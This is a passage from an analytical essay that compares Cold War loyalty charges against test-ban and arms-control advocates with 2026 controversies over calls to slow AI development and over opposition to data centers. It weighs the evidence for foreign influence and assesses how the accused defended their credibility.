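Most of these disputes included a real question about consequences, such as whether a test ban would help the Soviet Union. The argument then moved to why people favored the ban. Sometimes this happened because a critic took his objection to people whose job was to investigate loyalty. The historian Paul Rubinson reports in *Redefining Science* that in 1952 Edward Teller told the FBI the hydrogen bomb "would have been a reality at least one year ago" without Oppenheimer's opposition. Teller said he wanted Oppenheimer off the advisory committee because of his bad advice and policies. The FBI was better equipped to look into Oppenheimer's friends than to check Teller's claim about the delay, which other physicists could have done.

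Motives are also easier to investigate than consequences. The board could only guess whether Oppenheimer had delayed the bomb, and Congress can only estimate how a safety rule would change the American lead. Evidence of motive, such as donations, friendships and old letters, already exists, and an investigator can subpoena it. That evidence can take up a whole hearing, though it is little help in judging the policy.

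A policy charge also lasts longer when nobody says what would refute it. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could slow down. She reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. She argues that people keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up, partly because they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. If no lead is ever large enough, supporters of a slowdown can't win the argument by showing how large the lead is, and critics may start to wonder why they persist.

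The call for a slowdown has already drawn this kind of attention. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces the employees' letter of July 2026 to a network of effective altruists. Its evidence includes one nonprofit leader's account on the movement's online forum and another's donation to a political committee that Anthropic largely funds through an intermediary. Readers may reasonably want to know who helped organize the letter, but a forum account has no bearing on whether AI companies are close to automating their own research, which was the signers' reason for writing.

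Chinese state media have also attributed hidden motives to people calling for AI safety. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) claims that the US executives' "ulterior motive" is to keep control of the market.

Critics of a policy don't always go on to accuse its supporters of disloyalty or foreign backing. In 1952 Paul Nitze argued against postponing the hydrogen bomb test without questioning anyone's loyalty. David Sacks cited Kimi K3 in attacking regulation without claiming that China was behind it. Senator Joseph McCarthy went in the opposite direction, from a charge of espionage to one about policy.

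### Real campaigns and the people they did not direct

Moscow did try to use Western peace movements, and Chinese operators did post about American data centers. Accusers were usually right that such efforts existed but wrong about who took part in them. The mistake is easy to make because a foreign government has good reason to support a domestic movement that suits it, whether or not the movement's members know.

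Such support proves little, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing directs a particular American group. Suppose China would run fake accounts on the group's subject 90 percent of the time if it directed the group and 80 percent of the time if it didn't. Discovering the accounts should raise the analyst's estimate only to 11 percent. Suppose instead that the analyst finds records of instructions and payments, and that such records turn up in half of the cases where a government directs a group and in 1 percent of the others. The estimate should then rise to about 85 percent. This difference is why the Florida jury in the Romain case had better grounds than Congress has had so far on data centers.

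Sam Lyman has conceded much of this about the data center campaign. When he published his second report in June 2026, he called most of the organizing "normal civic life in America." The press release, *China-Aligned 'Ground Game' Stalled or Blocked $23.6 Billion in American AI Infrastructure* (Bitcoin Policy Institute, 2026), says public records can't show who pays for most of the Party for Socialism and Liberation's activism and can't rule out foreign money. Eleven weeks later, Lyman testified to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee about a foreign influence campaign against American AI, according to a Bitcoin Policy Institute announcement (2026).

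Missing records are a good reason to ask for disclosure, but they are not evidence of foreign funding. An accuser who treats them as evidence puts the burden of proof on the accused, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it told Oppenheimer that its allegations raised questions "until disproved."

Darren Linvill, a researcher outside the dispute who studies online manipulation at Clemson University, told NPR that he and his team "haven't found much" in their search for coordinated Chinese efforts (The Next Web, 2026). Opposition to data centers also became widespread. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which voters were evenly split over building a data center nearby in August 2025, but 71 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favor by May 2026. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate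 anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, adds that Republicans lead 55 percent of the opposition, which fits poorly with a campaign run by a Marxist party.

Suspicion sometimes had a basis. One of Lattimore's assistants later admitted spying for Moscow, and Du Bois's center grew out of a meeting called by a vice-president of the Partisans of Peace. But McCarran's subcommittee and Du Bois's prosecutors relied heavily on how closely the views of the accused matched Moscow's.

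### What each defense gained and cost

The accused defended their credibility in six main ways. The best defenses answered the charge without making the accused give up what they wanted. Verifiable proposals did this best, followed by respected sponsors, narrow technical argument, classified access, refusal to cooperate, and the exclusion of suspect members. This ranking is approximate because it rests on a handful of cases, and the middle places are close.

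Verifiable proposals did best because they directly addressed the policy charge. Senators could vote for the 1963 test ban without trusting Moscow, and voters could support a freeze that bound both sides. But campaigners could ask only for what instruments or inspectors could check, and opponents could keep raising the standard for verification. They did so with decoupling, which is partly why a comprehensive test ban failed.

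Governments can also use verification for their own purposes. Rubinson writes that American officials added conditions to Oppenheimer's plan for United Nations control of atomic energy, and that these conditions would have locked in American superiority. Chinese critics now make a similar charge about Amodei's plan.

Respected sponsors helped the freeze campaign a great deal, but they gave little protection to SANE, which had Paul Tillich and Oscar Hammerstein, or to the Institute of Pacific Relations, which had Rockefeller money and the support of businessmen. The freeze's sponsors were more useful because some, including a former CIA director and the Catholic bishops, had opposed Moscow publicly or professionally. Sponsors also have their own views and come under pressure themselves, as the bishops did when the White House asked them to soften their letter.

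Sticking to narrow technical arguments protected the physicists who studied missile defense and preserved social science at the National Science Foundation. It also won the test ban campaign an important ally in 1995. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* reports that JASON, a group of mostly physicists who advise the government, found no technical reason that year for the United States not to sign a permanent ban. President Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Experts who confine themselves to technical questions leave the political decision to others, and their opponents can usually find experts too. In Geneva in 1959, American and Soviet scientists split along national lines over the same seismic data.

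Scientists could also gather evidence without access to secrets or official permission. Volunteers for the Baby Tooth Survey in St. Louis collected about 300,000 children's teeth between 1958 and 1970. Researchers found that levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, had risen most sharply in the teeth during periods of heavy testing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* credits such evidence with turning the public against testing. Many of the teeth arrived after the 1963 treaty, so the full collection can't have influenced it. But parents could understand the findings, and a senator couldn't dismiss them by asking who had circulated a petition.

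Classified access let Hans Bethe answer Teller with full knowledge of the weapons. But a government can withdraw access, as happened to Oppenheimer, and it may insist on reviewing what insiders publish.

Insiders may also have interests the public can't see. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues in his book *Strange Stability* that leading arms controllers represented weapons contractors and military laboratories while presenting themselves as independent. A discussion of the book, also titled *Strange Stability* (Matias 2026), recounts the book's version of how Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin became famous critics of missile defense. They sent *Scientific American* a draft supporting the weapon, and the editors steered them toward opposing it. Both were working for weapons makers at the time. If Wilson is right, Bethe was less independent than his admirers thought,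 though his technical arguments might still have been sound.

Refusing to cooperate was less risky than it looked. Pauling refused to name his helpers in 1960, and in April 1962 he picketed the White House over nuclear tests before going in to dine with President Kennedy and other Nobel laureates, as *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) recounts. Lattimore answered questions for twelve days, and his answers became the basis of the perjury case against him. The foundations cooperated fully with one committee, and then another investigated them.

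But Pauling had a Nobel Prize and a cause that was gaining support, and Du Bois's refusal to register led to an indictment. Refusal also works better when the withheld information wouldn't settle the charge, as with the names of Pauling's helpers. The records that Singham's groups are withholding might settle it.

Excluding suspect members was the least successful response. SANE lost supporters by doing it, and the accusations continued. The freeze campaign is evidence that exclusion wasn't necessary, since the House backed a freeze even after the FBI reported that Communists had taken part in the campaign. However, the campaign's organizers worked in a less fearful period.

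### Experts who shaped policy

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler argues that a group of American experts created the idea of nuclear arms control and persuaded governments to adopt it. He calls the group an epistemic community, a network with an accepted claim to expert knowledge on a policy question. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal.

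Adler argues that no leader had experienced a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations had to come from theory. Experts supplied the theory, and the US government chose some of their ideas as the basis for negotiation. Those ideas then spread to Soviet officials and shaped the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The experts belonged to several factions, but they agreed on enough to defeat their rivals.

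The test ban fits much of this account. A panel of scientists recommended a ban, Eisenhower opened talks, and Bethe and others tried to persuade Soviet scientists to accept their methods. Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* also credits elite physicists with using their influence on policy to secure arms control measures. Adler's notes list the members of the first President's Science Advisory Committee. Two of them, I. I. Rabi and Jerrold Zacharias, belonged to the supposed ZORC group that a witness had described with suspicion at Oppenheimer's hearing three years earlier.

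Expertise alone did not persuade officials. Oppenheimer's 1952 panel had eminent members and access to secrets, but Dean Acheson and Robert Lovett quickly dismissed its proposal to delay the hydrogen bomb test. Adler says that governments select among experts' ideas, but that doesn't explain why they choose some over others. Sputnik, the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout all made officials more receptive to arms control. Adler gives the peace movement a supporting role, noting that SANE sometimes backed the arms controllers and that peace campaigners helped make room for arms control by setting disarmament aside.

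Wilson objects to Adler's kind of story more fundamentally. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says strategists wanted to protect American missiles and bombers from attack before they had a theory of why this would keep the peace. On his account, they often used the theory to justify policies they preferred for other reasons, and they always called for more weapons research. The two accounts are more compatible than Wilson suggests, because a theory can serve strategists' interests and still persuade two governments to limit their weapons, as this one did in the 1972 treaty.

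Some effective altruists have taken Adler's experts as a model, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum calls them "in many ways similar" to the movement. AI safety researchers share a broad goal, and many share values. They disagree more about cause and effect, especially about how likely people are to lose control of AI. They also have few agreed standards for what counts as evidence, though the government's measurements of cyber ability are a start. Adler's community could contain factions, but its members offered officials a common theory. Qian found no agreement in Washington even on how large a lead would make a slowdown safe.

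### The price of access

Rubinson calls the verdict against Oppenheimer "an ultimatum" to other scientists, few of whom broke with the government. A new group of advisers kept its influence partly by leaving moral objections out of its advice. Officials treated science as a technical service to national security and dismissed moral criticism of nuclear weapons as "emotional."

Rabi's career fits this pattern well. In 1949 he called the hydrogen bomb evil, and five years later the committee he chaired declined to comment on the military value of a nuclear-powered aircraft. The missile defense study of the 1980s also fits, because it took no position on whether the country should want such a defense.

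Rubinson's dissertation, *Containing science*, goes further and calls the result the "consistent defeat of scientists' dissent." That is too strong, because the 1963 treaty stopped three governments from testing in the atmosphere, which Pauling had demanded on moral grounds, even though underground tests continued. Moral argument also helped the freeze campaign in churches and at the ballot box, though not with Reagan. Rubinson's account is better at explaining who kept a role in government than what campaigners could achieve outside it.

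Jessica Wang's history, *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, begins earlier, just after World War II, when atomic scientists campaigned openly for civilian control of nuclear energy and won. As anti-Communism grew, they withdrew and negotiated privately for smaller gains. According to Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of the book, this seemed to work at first but left them without significant influence on science and security policy. Scientists who answered investigators by proclaiming their loyalty also tacitly accepted the investigators' right to ask about it.

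SANE's history supports Wang's last point, since its leaders accepted Senator Thomas Dodd's question when they reorganized their New York groups. The experience of social scientists supports her broader argument. Their alliance with natural scientists did not prevent the Reagan budget cuts, and they did better once they lobbied Congress openly. But the atomic scientists won their public campaign in 1946, before the Soviet bomb and the Korean War, so a change in the political climate may explain as much of what followed as their change of method does. Wang's study also ends with the Oppenheimer affair, so it does not cover the real influence that Bethe and his colleagues gained from inside the government a few years later.

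The US government helped promote even the natural scientists' reputation for independence. *Merchants of Certainty*, a 2024 review essay by Sarah Bridger, discusses the historian Audra Wolfe's finding that the CIA at key moments funded efforts to present science as free inquiry, immune to political meddling. Many scientists sincerely believed in that ideal, and neither secret American money nor Soviet approval made them agents.

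### Where the comparison breaks down

During the Cold War, the US government controlled nuclear weapons, and most of the scientists who wanted to limit them stood to lose money or influence by speaking out. In 2026 private companies build frontier AI, and the heads of two of the largest have called for slowing it down. Anyone who accuses them of wanting America to lose has to explain why they would give up their own lead. The suspicion that they have commercial motives is easier to defend.

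Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which opposes concentrated corporate power, thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but he also notes that cheaper rivals threaten their business. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Rules that slowed open-weight models would help protect the companies' investments. Wilson's findings suggest that the Cold War case differed partly because voters didn't know about some arms controllers' financial interests.

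A nuclear scientist needed a government clearance to study the most important evidence, while an outside AI researcher needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. Embedded evaluators may therefore face a version of Rubinson's problem. They will know more than outside critics, but a company that dislikes their findings could end their access unless the law protects it.

AI is also much harder to monitor than nuclear tests. A training run leaves nothing like the debris of an atmospheric explosion, so inspectors would need access to chips or training records. The defense that worked best in the Cold War, that compliance could be verified, is therefore the hardest one for AI safety advocates to use.

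The two periods also differ in how a foreign government could influence Americans. The American Communist Party had members who accepted its discipline, and Moscow had wide influence over the party. When senators asked whether party members ran a petition or a peace group, the answer could reveal a chain of command from Moscow, though it often didn't. Nothing comparable connects Beijing to AI safety groups. Barring members of the Party for Socialism and Liberation from an AI safety organization would answer an accusation that officials haven't publicly made.

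Moscow also supported the test ban in public, whereas Chinese officials and experts have rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's second essay, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount." Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace.

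This weakens the influence charge against supporters of a slowdown, because they aren't repeating Beijing's position. It doesn't weaken the charge against opponents of data centers, whose complaints Chinese state media have repeated. It also makes the policy charge more serious. In the test ban talks, the Soviet government at least wanted an agreement, and the two sides argued over its terms. Chinese experts at the forum favored cooperation on safety, including a shared definition of AI accidents, but the American and Chinese governments don't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the month before.
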